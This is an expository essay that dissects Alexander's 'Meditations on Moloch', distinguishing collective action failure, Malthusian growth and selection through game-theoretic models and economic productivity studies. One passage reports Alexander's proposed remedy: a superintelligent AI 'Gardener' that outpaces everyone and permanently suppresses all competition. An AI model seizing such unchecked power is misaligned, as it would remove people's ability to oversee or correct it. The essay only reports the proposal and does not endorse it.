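# Collective action failure, Malthusian growth and selection pressure: the different mechanisms called Moloch

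## What the Moloch essay says and the ideas needed to test it

In writing about technology and society, Moloch is a name for whatever makes competing parties sacrifice things they value without gaining an advantage over each other. The usage comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted on his blog Slate Star Codex on July 30, 2014. In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrifice their children. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where Moloch stands for a civilisation of prisons, factories and banks, and he kept the idea of a bargain in which you win by giving up what you love most.

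Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. He introduces the question with a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, a parody scripture, in which a man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other. She asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want. He replies that nobody wants it and everybody hates it, and she answers that they should stop. Alexander's answer to his own question is that nobody in particular keeps the system going, and that people together hold it in place by following their own incentives. His extreme case is an imaginary country with two rules: every citizen must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Each citizen obeys for fear of the others, who are just as afraid. The demon Moloch is a deliberate fiction,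 which Alexander likes because picturing the system as an agent shows how unlike an agent it is.

### The fourteen examples and what Alexander makes of them

Alexander then gives fourteen less contrived examples of what he calls multipolar traps, in which many parties act with no one in charge and end up with a result none of them wants.

1. The prisoner's dilemma: two players betray each other and both do worse than if neither had.
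2. Dollar auctions: odd bidding rules lead someone, one sensible-looking step at a time, to pay $10 for a one-dollar bill.
3. Fish farms on a lake: each owner saves money by not filtering waste, and the pollution eats up everyone's profit.
4. The Malthusian trap: rats on an island breed up to the limit of the food, and the rats that make art disappear.
5. Capitalism: a garment maker who pays workers more loses out to cheaper rivals.
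6. The two-income trap: couples take second jobs to bid for houses in good school districts, and get the houses they would have had anyway.
7. Agriculture: farming peoples displace hunter-gatherers, even if hunting and gathering was the better life.
8. Arms races: countries pour money into weapons because their neighbours might.
9. Cancer: a cell that puts its resources into copying itself outgrows the others, and then the body dies.
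10. The race to the bottom: governments cut taxes and regulation to attract business until none has an edge.
11. Education: students chase degrees because employers hire by college, and neither side gains by changing alone.
12. Science: no researcher gains by adopting stricter statistics alone, and no journal by printing duller but sounder results.
13. Government corruption: officials keep up corporate subsidies for fear of losing donors to an opponent.
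14. Congress: members please their own districts at the country's expense, so voters like their representative and despise the institution.

The first ten are full traps, in which competition is strong enough to eliminate whatever does not help a party compete. In education, science, corruption and Congress, some outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition. Nobody there is reduced to subsistence, but resources are wasted year after year and no insider can fix the problem.

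Alexander twice describes the pattern his examples share. After the tenth example, he writes that once one agent learns to compete better by sacrificing a shared value, its competitors must sacrifice it too or be replaced by less scrupulous rivals. Everyone ends up equally competitive again, and the value is permanently lost. In his more general version, agents competing to maximise some quantity X get a chance to trade another value for more X. Those who take it prosper and those who refuse "die out". Eventually everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but their absolute position is worse. This repeats until people have no other values left to trade.

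Both summaries combine processes that can occur separately. A firm that sees the trade and makes it has made a decision. If a firm refuses the trade and goes bankrupt, the industry changes even though nobody in it has changed their mind. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first example on the list, neither player dies out.

If competition did only this, conditions would already be as bad as they could get, and Alexander gives four reasons why they are not. The first is excess resources. Animals that find a dead whale on the sea floor have plenty to eat until they breed enough to use up the surplus, and he thinks humanity is in a similar period. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work out of his slaves, so cruelty stops being profitable before it reaches its worst. The third is the need to satisfy people. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow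 coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. Alexander calls this arrangement fragile, since a pesticide the customers have not heard of, a surplus of workers or a coffee-picking robot would be enough to break it. The fourth, and the only one he counts as a good reason, is coordination, by which he means agreements with some way of enforcing them. Examples are a government with police and students who shun cheats.

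He argues that technology threatens the whole arrangement. Machines need no sleep, agents that can copy themselves would soon use up any surplus, and a fully automated firm needs no human workers and perhaps no human customers. Better communication helps people coordinate, but he doubts it will help enough. He considers monarchy, on the theory that a king has already won every competition, but concedes that the country would then depend on one man's whims. A well-run society cannot escape competition by walling itself off, because everyone outside still competes with it. His solution is a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that shares human values and gets so far ahead of everyone else that it can permanently suppress all competition, including competition for its own position.

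That remedy is so large because the essay treats fourteen cases as one phenomenon. Alexander grants that an ordinary government could solve the fish farm problem. Whether something equally modest could solve each of the other problems depends on what causes it.

### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and externality

Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, when no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an announcement test for this. A set of choices passes if nobody would want to reconsider after all the players announced their choices at the same moment. In the electric-shock country, universal obedience passes because a lone rebel dies. Universal disobedience also passes, because nobody has a reason to start the shocks again if nobody will punish them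 for refusing. An equilibrium can therefore be dreadful, and there can be more than one.

Holt and Roth point out that an equilibrium can be interpreted in several ways. It can be advice that no player has reason to ignore, or an agreement that holds without an enforcer. It can also be the resting point of a process in which a population moves towards the strategies with the highest payoff. This last interpretation doesn't require anyone to be rational, or even to think. Biologists use it with reproductive success as the payoff.

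The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case of a bad equilibrium. In the version told in *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole; if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is cooperation with one's partner and confessing is defection. Four letters stand for what a player can get: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, the game looks like this, with the row player's payoff first:

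| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and so does Column, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The dilemma depends only on the order T > R > P > S, but the sizes of the payoffs can matter when players meet repeatedly. Here, steady cooperation gives each player 3 per round, while taking turns to exploit each other gives an average of 2.5. The *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that the payoffs don't have to be selfish, since people pursuing any goals, including charitable ones, can all fall short of them in this way.

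People do not always defect in practice. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Nash fairly objected that repetition makes it a different game, so the result is weak evidence about a single round. But Holt and Roth report that players in many later experiments have also cooperated to some extent. They conclude that the equilibrium shows where cooperation will be hard to maintain, even when it predicts behavior poorly. Alexander's claim that neither prisoner can bring about the better outcome describes their incentives correctly, but it is too strong as a prediction.

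An externality is an effect on other people that the price of a transaction leaves out. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, uses the textbook example of a polluting firm, which counts its own production costs but ignores the costs to its neighbours. Because the firm's private cost is lower than the social cost, it produces too much.

Alexander's fish farm example involves both an externality and a prisoner's dilemma. It comes from Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), which he first wrote about five years before reposting it. A thousand farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If k farms run no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − k. An owner who switches off a filter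 saves $300 and loses $1 to the added pollution, a gain of $299 however many others have already done it. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms' combined earnings fall by $700. Once more than 300 owners have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than the $700 each farm would earn if all of them filtered, and when all thousand have switched off, nobody earns anything. In the notation of the matrix, T is 999, R is 700, P is 0 and S, the payoff to the last owner still filtering, is −299.

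Slate Star Codex cites the collapse of Canada's northern cod fishery as a real counterpart, where nobody wanted to fish less while competitors caught what they left. Alexander infers that voluntary pacts fail in practice and that somebody has to use force. The collapse supports his conclusion in that case, but the experiments count against it as a general rule.

An externality alone does not make a trap. The same piece describes a man who sells his house to an incompetent wasp farmer, whose wasps then sting the whole neighbourhood. Buyer and seller are both content. The neighbours have a grievance against the farmer, but he would not be better off stopping unless they paid him to.

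### Three mechanisms that could produce the same complaint

The fish farmers are in a collective action failure. They know what they are doing and can see a result they all prefer, but they choose otherwise because each does better that way. Their behaviour depends on the payoffs, so changing the payoffs can change it by the following month. A $400 fine for running without a filter would be enough, without replacing any of the thousand owners or improving their character.

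Malthusian dynamics, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, require no such choice. Each pair of Alexander's rats has a dozen young, so each generation is six times the size of the last. A single pair would have more than 15,000 descendants in the fifth generation, on an island that can feed 10,000. From about then on, hunger kills as many rats as are born beyond that limit, and the survivors get just enough to live on. If the plants became twice as productive, the island would end up with about 20,000 rats, each with as little food as before. No rat has to be greedier than its ancestors for this to happen, because the population grows whenever there is spare food and uses it up.

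Selection, or differential survival, changes the makeup of a population. The prisoner's dilemma matrix can describe it even when no one makes decisions. Suppose animals cooperate or defect by instinct and meet at random, and the payoffs are numbers of offspring. When half the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 1.5 offspring and a defector 3. Defectors also do better at every other mixture, so their share grows each generation, and the average payoff falls from near 3, when almost all cooperate, towards 1, when almost all defect. On Alexander's island, selection works alongside population growth. Breeding makes food scarce, and rats that forage then survive better than rats that compose. But either process can happen without the other, since identical rats would still starve if they outgrew their food supply, and one variant can displace another while there is plenty for both.

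### The order of questions

The same matrix can describe farmers who calculate and animals that cannot, so drawing one up does not show which mechanism is at work. It makes sense to look at the parties first.

1. Does anyone choose? Look for parties who could act differently and who understand what would follow. Government ministers in an arms race can do this and tumour cells cannot. Where nobody chooses, go straight to population and replacement, the last two questions here.
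2. What are the payoffs? Rank the four outcomes for each party by what that party really prefers. The order T > R > P > S gives a prisoner's dilemma. Other orders give games in which the parties only need reassurance about each other, or in which they have no failure to repair.
3. Is reward a matter of rank? Where the best school district goes to the highest bidders, an equal extra effort by every family changes nobody's place. The effort is then pure loss to the families, even if each of them was right to make it.
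4. Does population respond to income? If any surplus brings more mouths until it is gone, higher output will not last as higher income per head, however well the parties cooperate on everything except their numbers.
5. Do some variants replace others? This needs asking even when somebody plainly chooses. Owners of garment firms set wages deliberately, and bankruptcy may still remove the generous ones. If replacement is doing most of the work, persuading the present owners to pay more will achieve little, because those who agree will be the first to go out of business.

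## Deciding whether actors choose the outcome or are selected for it

The prisoner's dilemma table with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0 describes two players who reason that they should defect. It also describes a large population of animals that cooperate or defect by instinct, meet in random pairs and have offspring in proportion to their payoffs. No animal changes its behaviour, but the population still ends up consisting of defectors.

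Game theorists call the second case an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, in which a type with persistently low payoffs disappears. In his blog post *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Jonah Wilberg treats this model as the best reading of Alexander's essay. He contrasts it with a single game between two prisoners, in which a low payoff eliminates nobody.

### How a population of fixed types comes to defect

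Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator gets 3 when it meets another cooperator, which happens with probability x, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 3x. A defector gets 5 when it meets a cooperator and 1 when it meets another defector, so it averages 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore average 1 + x more than cooperators at any value of x. Weighted by the share of each type, the average payoff for the whole population is 1 + 3x − x².

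The replicator equation turns these payoffs into a forecast. In the step-by-step form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a type's new share is its old share times its own payoff, divided by the average payoff. For cooperators in this game:

x′ = x · 3x / (1 + 3x − x²)

If 90% of the animals cooperate, cooperators average 2.7 offspring, defectors 4.6 and the population 2.89. The new share of cooperators is 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84%. Repeating the calculation gives this decline:

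| Generation | Cooperators | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Even the defectors' payoff drops, from 4.6 for the first defectors to just over 1, because they run out of cooperators to exploit.

A population of cooperators alone would stay that way, because the equation only changes the proportions of types already present. But the cooperators would not survive the arrival of even a small group of defectors.

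Under selection, whether cooperation survives can also depend on the size of the temptation payoff, T, and on who meets whom, details that make no difference to two reasoning players in a single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which players sit on a square grid and play only against their neighbours. With T=2.8, R=1.1, P=0.1 and S=0, defectors took over the whole grid within six generations. When T was lowered to 1.2 and everything else stayed the same, cooperators and defectors continued to coexist. Both sets of payoffs have the order T > R > P > S, so two reasoning strangers meeting once would defect in either case.

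### What selection needs, and how fast it works

Selection needs more than competition to have lasting effects. Fog (2009), in *Towards a universal theory of competition and selection*, lists the standard Darwinian requirements as variation, selection and inheritance. Low pay will therefore spread by selection among garment firms only if firms differ in what they pay, the difference affects which of them last or grow, and later firms resemble the ones that did well.

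The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, quantifies this. In its simple form, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, so it is zero if every individual has the same trait or the same number of offspring. If each cooperator among the animals above scores 1 and each defector scores 0, the average score starts at 0.9. The covariance is 0.9 × (2.7 / 2.89) − 0.9, or about −0.059, which lowers the average to 0.841, the same 84% as before.

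Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, emphasizes that fitness is relative. A gene that saved its whole species from extinction would not become more common as a result, because it would have helped animals without the gene just as much. Similarly, each filter in Alexander's fish farm example helps all the farms equally, but only its owner pays for it. If the poorest farms closed first, selection would remove the filters even if no owner thought about the savings.

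The simple equation assumes that offspring resemble their parents. Yudkowsky gives nutrition as an example of what this leaves out. If everyone eats better, average height rises even if tall people don't have more children, so an extra term is needed for change that doesn't come from differences in reproduction. Among firms, that term covers every decision to behave differently.

Selection can also be slow. Suppose scrupulous firms and ruthless firms each have half of a market, and the scrupulous firms grow by 5% a year and the ruthless ones by 10%. Each year the ratio of ruthless to scrupulous business rises by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. The scrupulous firms' share falls to 10% when the ratio reaches 9, which takes ln 9 / ln 1.048, or about 47 years. Over that time their business grows about tenfold, so their share can fall this far without any of them going bankrupt. If the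 market could not grow, the same gap in growth rates would force them to shrink.

A board of directors can make the same change in an afternoon, so speed helps show whether firms chose the change or were selected for it. For selection alone to take a market from an even split between scrupulous and ruthless firms to 90% ruthless in two years, the ruthless firms would have to triple in size relative to the scrupulous ones each year. If their relative growth was much slower than that, most of the change must have come from firms that switched.

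### Why neither the trend nor the managers can settle it

Apart from its speed, the shape of a trend is little help in deciding whether actors choose the outcome or are selected for it. In one model of learning, each player compares payoffs from the last round with a randomly chosen player and may switch to that player's strategy if it did better. The larger the difference, the more likely the player is to switch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule produces the replicator equation. A population of imitators who all survive can therefore follow the same curve as a population of fixed types who breed and die. A graph of how many firms pay low wages will not show whether firms are copying each other or higher-paying firms are going out of business.

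Asking the people in charge may not show whether they chose an outcome or were selected for it, as Alchian (1950) explains in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics replied that managers facing an uncertain future cannot know which action would do that. Alchian answered that much of economics would survive even if managers had no foresight at all, because firms that make a profit stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do.

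He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might take them for shrewd planners. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, even though no driver has changed route.

The same thing can happen when wages rise. Firms that already used less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive, so the average amount of labour per unit of capital falls even if no firm adjusts its workforce. Alchian's prediction is about the set of firms that remains, so a survey asking managers whether they had adjusted their workforces would not detect this effect, even if they all answered truthfully.

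Survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won equally often. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many others started.

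Alchian expected real firms to copy whatever seemed to work for others, not to act at random. He suggested that imitation, innovation and profit do in an economy what heredity, mutation and natural selection do in biology. He also pointed out that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so even a lazy firm is safe if the others are lazier. It follows that a generous employer can last a long time among other generous employers, but is at risk once a cheaper rival enters the market.

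### Following the same firms over time

Records of individual firms distinguish the two processes. Suppose an industry has two firms of equal size, one paying $24 an hour and the other $16, so the average is $20. Some years later the average is $16. The higher-paying firm may have cut its pay to $16, with both firms staying in business. Or it may have closed without changing its pay, and the other firm took on its workers at $16. The industry average is the same in both cases, but in the first a firm decided to cut pay, and in the second the mix of firms changed.

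Economists have a standard way of making this split, which they usually apply to productivity. In Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, the change in an industry's average has these parts:

- Within: each surviving plant's own change, weighted by its initial share of the industry.
- Between: changes in the shares of surviving plants, which raise the average if plants that were already better than average expand.
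- Cross: the product of the two changes, which is positive if plants that improve also expand.
- Net entry: the effect of new plants that are better than the old industry average and of departing plants that were worse.

In the pay example, if the generous firm cuts pay by $8, the within effect is 0.5 × (−$8) = −$4, which accounts for the whole fall in average pay. If the firm closes instead, the within effect is zero. Its exit lowers average pay by $2, and the expansion of the low-paying firm lowers it by the other $2.

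Foster and colleagues applied the method to American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, when multifactor productivity (output for a given combination of labour, capital and materials) grew by about 10%. The within part accounted for 48% of the growth, the between part for −8%, the cross part for 34% and net entry for 26%. They also tried a second method, which is less sensitive to errors in the data. It uses averages of the starting and final years and has no cross term. With this method, the within part accounted for 65%, the between part for 10% and net entry for 25%.

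So about half to two thirds of the improvement took place inside plants that stayed open, and about a quarter came from turnover. The turnover figure is more reliable because it hardly depends on the method. The share from within plants ranged from 23% to 100% in earlier studies of multifactor productivity that Foster and colleagues reviewed. It also moves with the business cycle. By their first method, it was slightly negative in 1977–82, which ended in a severe slump, and 52% in the recovery of 1982–87. The length of the period also matters. Few plants open or close in a single year, but over the decade to 1987, plants that together had more than a quarter of all employment closed.

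Productivity seems to grow very differently in shops than in factories. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan) found that virtually all the growth in retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from more productive new establishments displacing much less productive ones. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2020) applied the 2001 method to factories in Chile and South Korea and found that the share of productivity growth due to entry and exit varied from period to period.

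Newer work on European and American manufacturers suggests that selection among established firms is weak. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, followed about 36,000 firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States from the early 2000s to 2007. They found that improvement within firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts in share between them. Productivity varied widely within industries. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was typically more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. If markets worked like the replicator equation, the more productive firms should have grown much faster, but productivity was only weakly related to growth. An earlier study they cite, of French and Italian manufacturers, found that relative productivity explained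 only about 3% to 5% of the variation in growth rates. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. De Santis, Reljic and Tamagni (2022) reached a similar conclusion for Italy with finer data, and judged learning within firms to be the more important driver.

There are several reasons to be careful with these results. Dosi and colleagues could not distinguish firms that had closed from firms that had dropped out of the database, so their finding is weak evidence about bankruptcy, which is how Alexander's generous employer fails. *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics* (Cherniwchan and Najjar, 2026) shows that applying the usual split to a sample of firms gives biased shares, and that correcting the bias meaningfully changes the results for India. *Productivity Decomposition in Heterogeneous Industries* (Dosi, Grazzi and colleagues, 2021) finds serious biases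 in the weighted averages when the firms in an industry differ a lot.

The results also depend on whether a study tracks plants or companies. When a company closes an old factory and builds a new one, plant records show an exit and an entry, although the same directors decided on both. These studies also all measure productivity, not wages or pollution. A scrupulous policy endangers a firm only by affecting its costs or sales, so if large differences in efficiency barely affect growth, a modest difference in wages probably doesn't either. This is an inference, and running the same split directly on wages or pollution would be a better test.

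A large within share also doesn't prove that firms chose freely. If an owner cuts wages after watching a generous rival go bankrupt, the cut counts toward the within share because the owner's firm survived, even though fear of elimination caused it.

### Whether firms inherit enough to evolve

Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent companies go bankrupt and that the companies we see are more competent as a result. He denies that this is the kind of evolution that produced eyes and wings. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage therefore has time to spread through a population, which takes 768 generations in his example, and other genes can then build on it. A company that spins off another passes on some of its character, but much of that character depends on its senior people, who cannot be copied. Even if companies copied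 themselves perfectly, he estimates, they would have had at most ten generations so far.

He compares companies to stars. We are more likely to see stars that burn for a long time, but new stars do not inherit whatever made the old ones last. He thinks human designers supply nearly all of a company's complexity, and that selection by bankruptcy adds only "a handful of additional bits" of information.

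In the comments, one reader objected that ideas spread from firm to firm without any firm reproducing. Another cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth* to argue that selection acts on business plans rather than companies. Someone replied that business concepts are fuzzy and people copy them badly. A third commenter noted that firms pass on documents and software, which are digital and copy exactly.

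The most important objection for Moloch is that a single step of selection can be enough. The commenter's example is a self-replicating machine with a circuit that controls when it stops copying itself. One mutation that disables the circuit could start an unlimited spread. Giving up a value is often a step of this kind. Describing how a garment factory works may take hundreds of bits, but whether a fish farm runs its filter is a yes-or-no matter, which a few bits of selection can decide.

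Yudkowsky's argument still counts against one part of Alexander's account, the claim that a sacrificed value is gone for good. Suppose half of all new firms start out generous because their founders are, and the generous firms always fail first. Generosity will then be rare among old firms, but it will return with each new group of founders. It disappears permanently only if something stops new firms from starting out generous, for example if founders copy the survivors or if investors refuse to back anyone who doesn't.

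### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

If a campaign persuades every firm it approaches to raise pay, but average pay in the industry soon falls back, its organizers have probably mistaken selection for choice. The records of individual firms can confirm this or rule it out. Selection was at work if the firms that promised to pay more did so and then shrank or closed, whereas firms that stayed in business and quietly cut pay again chose to do so.

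This mistake matters more when selection is faster. Suppose campaigners convert enough firms in the market that is 90% ruthless to restore an even split. If ruthless firms grow 10% a year and the others grow 5%, the ruthless share takes 47 years to return to 90%, which most campaigners would call a success. If ruthless firms triple in size relative to the others every year, the share returns to 90% in two years.

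The opposite mistake is to blame the kind of people in charge for behavior that the payoffs cause. The mistake becomes clear when new people take over and behave like the old ones. If a conscientious buyer takes over a fish farm and switches off the filter by the end of the month, replacing the other 999 owners is unlikely to clean the lake. A quick reversal is also evidence that the payoffs are responsible. If the owners all switch their filters on the week a $400 fine takes effect, no farm has had time to fail, so the owners must have been responding to the payoffs all along.

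The hardest cases to classify are those in which a firm sincerely agrees to pay more, then gives up when it starts losing orders to cheaper rivals. Because the firm survives, its reversal will appear in the data as a decision. But a second appeal to the owner's conscience will work no better than the first, because holding out alone would bankrupt the firm.

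## Working out which game the actors are in

Once you know that the parties choose, you need to know what they prefer. With two players and two options, the order in which they rank the payoffs T, R, P and S determines which game they are in. Three questions to each player usually reveal it:

1. Would you still defect if you were sure the other would cooperate?
2. Would you still defect if you were sure the other would defect?
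3. Would you rather both cooperated than both defected?

| Game | Order | Example (T, R, P, S) | Answers | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | yes, yes, yes | both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 3, 4, 3, 0 | no, yes, yes | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4, 3, 0, 1 | yes, no, yes | one cooperates and the other defects; a mixed equilibrium |
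| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 3, 4, 0 | yes, yes, no | both defect |

Watching the players is often not enough to identify the game, because two sides that keep defecting could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or a stag hunt in which each expects the other to defect.

### Stag hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A shared stag is worth 4 to each of them and a hare is worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

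| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who is sure of a partner gets 4 for the stag and only 3 for a hare, so neither hunter is tempted to betray the other. They can still fail to cooperate if they doubt each other. If p is the chance that the other hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4p on average and a hare is worth 3, so a hunter should choose stag only if he is at least 75% sure of the other. Two hunters who are each 60% sure will both hunt hares, although both would prefer the stag and each thinks the other will probably hunt it.

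Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant here. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) defines risk dominance by what the players lose if they leave an equilibrium on their own. A hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium. Multiplying the two hunters' losses gives 1 for stag and 9 for hare, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant option is also the better choice if the other player is equally likely to choose either. The simpler rule of picking the option with the best worst case always favours the hare. If a hare were worth only 1, being 25% sure that the other hunter would choose stag would be enough to choose it too, and the stag equilibrium would be risk-dominant.

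Devetag and Ortmann review an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues that used a stag hunt paying 1,000 points for joint cooperation and 800 for the safe choice. Cooperating was the better bet only if a player was at least 80% sure that the other would cooperate too. Players met a new partner each round. Without communication, they regularly failed to reach joint cooperation. Letting one player send a message helped somewhat, and letting both send messages eliminated the failures.

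Larger groups find it much harder to reach the best equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people play a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Each person chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the payoff depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when another person chose 1 earned only $0.10. In all seven groups, the lowest number was 1 in every round after the third. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best equilibrium.

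The payoffs help explain the difference. If each of the others chooses either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile when there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. A player with one partner therefore needs to be 50% sure of that person, while a player with 15 others who decide independently needs to be about 95% sure of each.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several such experiments, recording the lowest choice in each group in the fifth round:

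| Group size | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 (best) | Lowest choice was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Weber then started groups with two students and added others, on a schedule that everyone knew, until each group had twelve. When newcomers could see the results of earlier rounds, several groups of twelve kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. When newcomers couldn't see those results, the lowest choice fell to 1 in every group, as it did in the five groups that started with twelve members.

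Devetag and Ortmann argue that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They point to later experiments in which groups did better when the best equilibrium paid more, when mistakes cost less or when there were more rounds. Van Huyck and colleagues had already found that groups moved quickly to the best outcome if choosing too high a number cost nothing. But the groups did worse again when the penalty returned, even though most had just coordinated. Weber notes that large groups have trouble even when they can communicate. The evidence is therefore much more encouraging for two parties who can talk than for fifteen who cannot.

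### Chicken and deadlock

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Swerving is cooperation. The worst outcome is a crash, so a driver who is sure the other will keep going should swerve.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You go straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both choose at random. Let q be the chance that the other driver swerves. Swerving is then worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average, and going straight is worth 4q. These are equal when q is one half, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves half the time and they crash 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Each averages 2, when both could have had 3 by swerving.

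Drivers swerve more often in this equilibrium when a crash is worse. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) use a version in which each driver loses 10 in a crash, while a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time, so the chance of a crash is 1%.

Deadlock needs no repair. Suppose two shops could both close on Sundays, but each makes more money when both are open than when both are closed:

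| | Other closes | Other opens |
|---|---|---|
| You close | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You open | 5, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both owners open, and both are better off than if they had agreed to close. The owners have not trapped each other, though their staff or neighbours may still object.

### The fish-farm lake in full

The fish farms on Alexander's lake are in a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. If m of the farms run filters, which cost $300 a month, a farm without a filter earns m dollars a month and a farm with one earns m − 300.

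| Farms filtering | Each farm with a filter | Each farm without | Whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
| 300 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 301 | $1 | $301 | $210,700 |
| 600 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 1,000 | $700 | – | $700,000 |

Defection is the dominant strategy, because running a filter always leaves its owner $299 worse off. But if more than 300 owners run filters, each of them earns more than if nobody on the lake did. With 301 filters, each owner who runs one earns $1 instead of nothing, even though the other 699 farms don't filter and earn $301 each.

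Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical voluntary Filter Pact that everyone signs except a man called Mike. Mike earns $999 while the signers earn $699, so they gradually disconnect their filters to earn as much as he does. The proposed solution is for one owner to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter.

Nothing happens to Mike under that pact. Suppose instead that 301 owners agree to filter on condition that the whole pact lapses if any member leaves. Each member earns $1 if everyone stays, but if anyone leaves, nobody filters and everyone earns nothing. No member gains by leaving, so the pact needs no king to enforce it.

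It matters whether the remaining members would really stop filtering if one left. In a pact of 301, stopping would cost them nothing, because 300 filtering farms earn 300 − 300 = $0 each anyway. A pact of all thousand owners would be far more valuable, and a member who left would lose $700 if it lapsed. But the other 999 could keep filtering and earn $699 each, which they would have to give up to punish him, so he might reasonably bet that they wouldn't stop. The pact of 301 has the most believable threat, but it yields only $210,700 in total, out of a possible $700,000.

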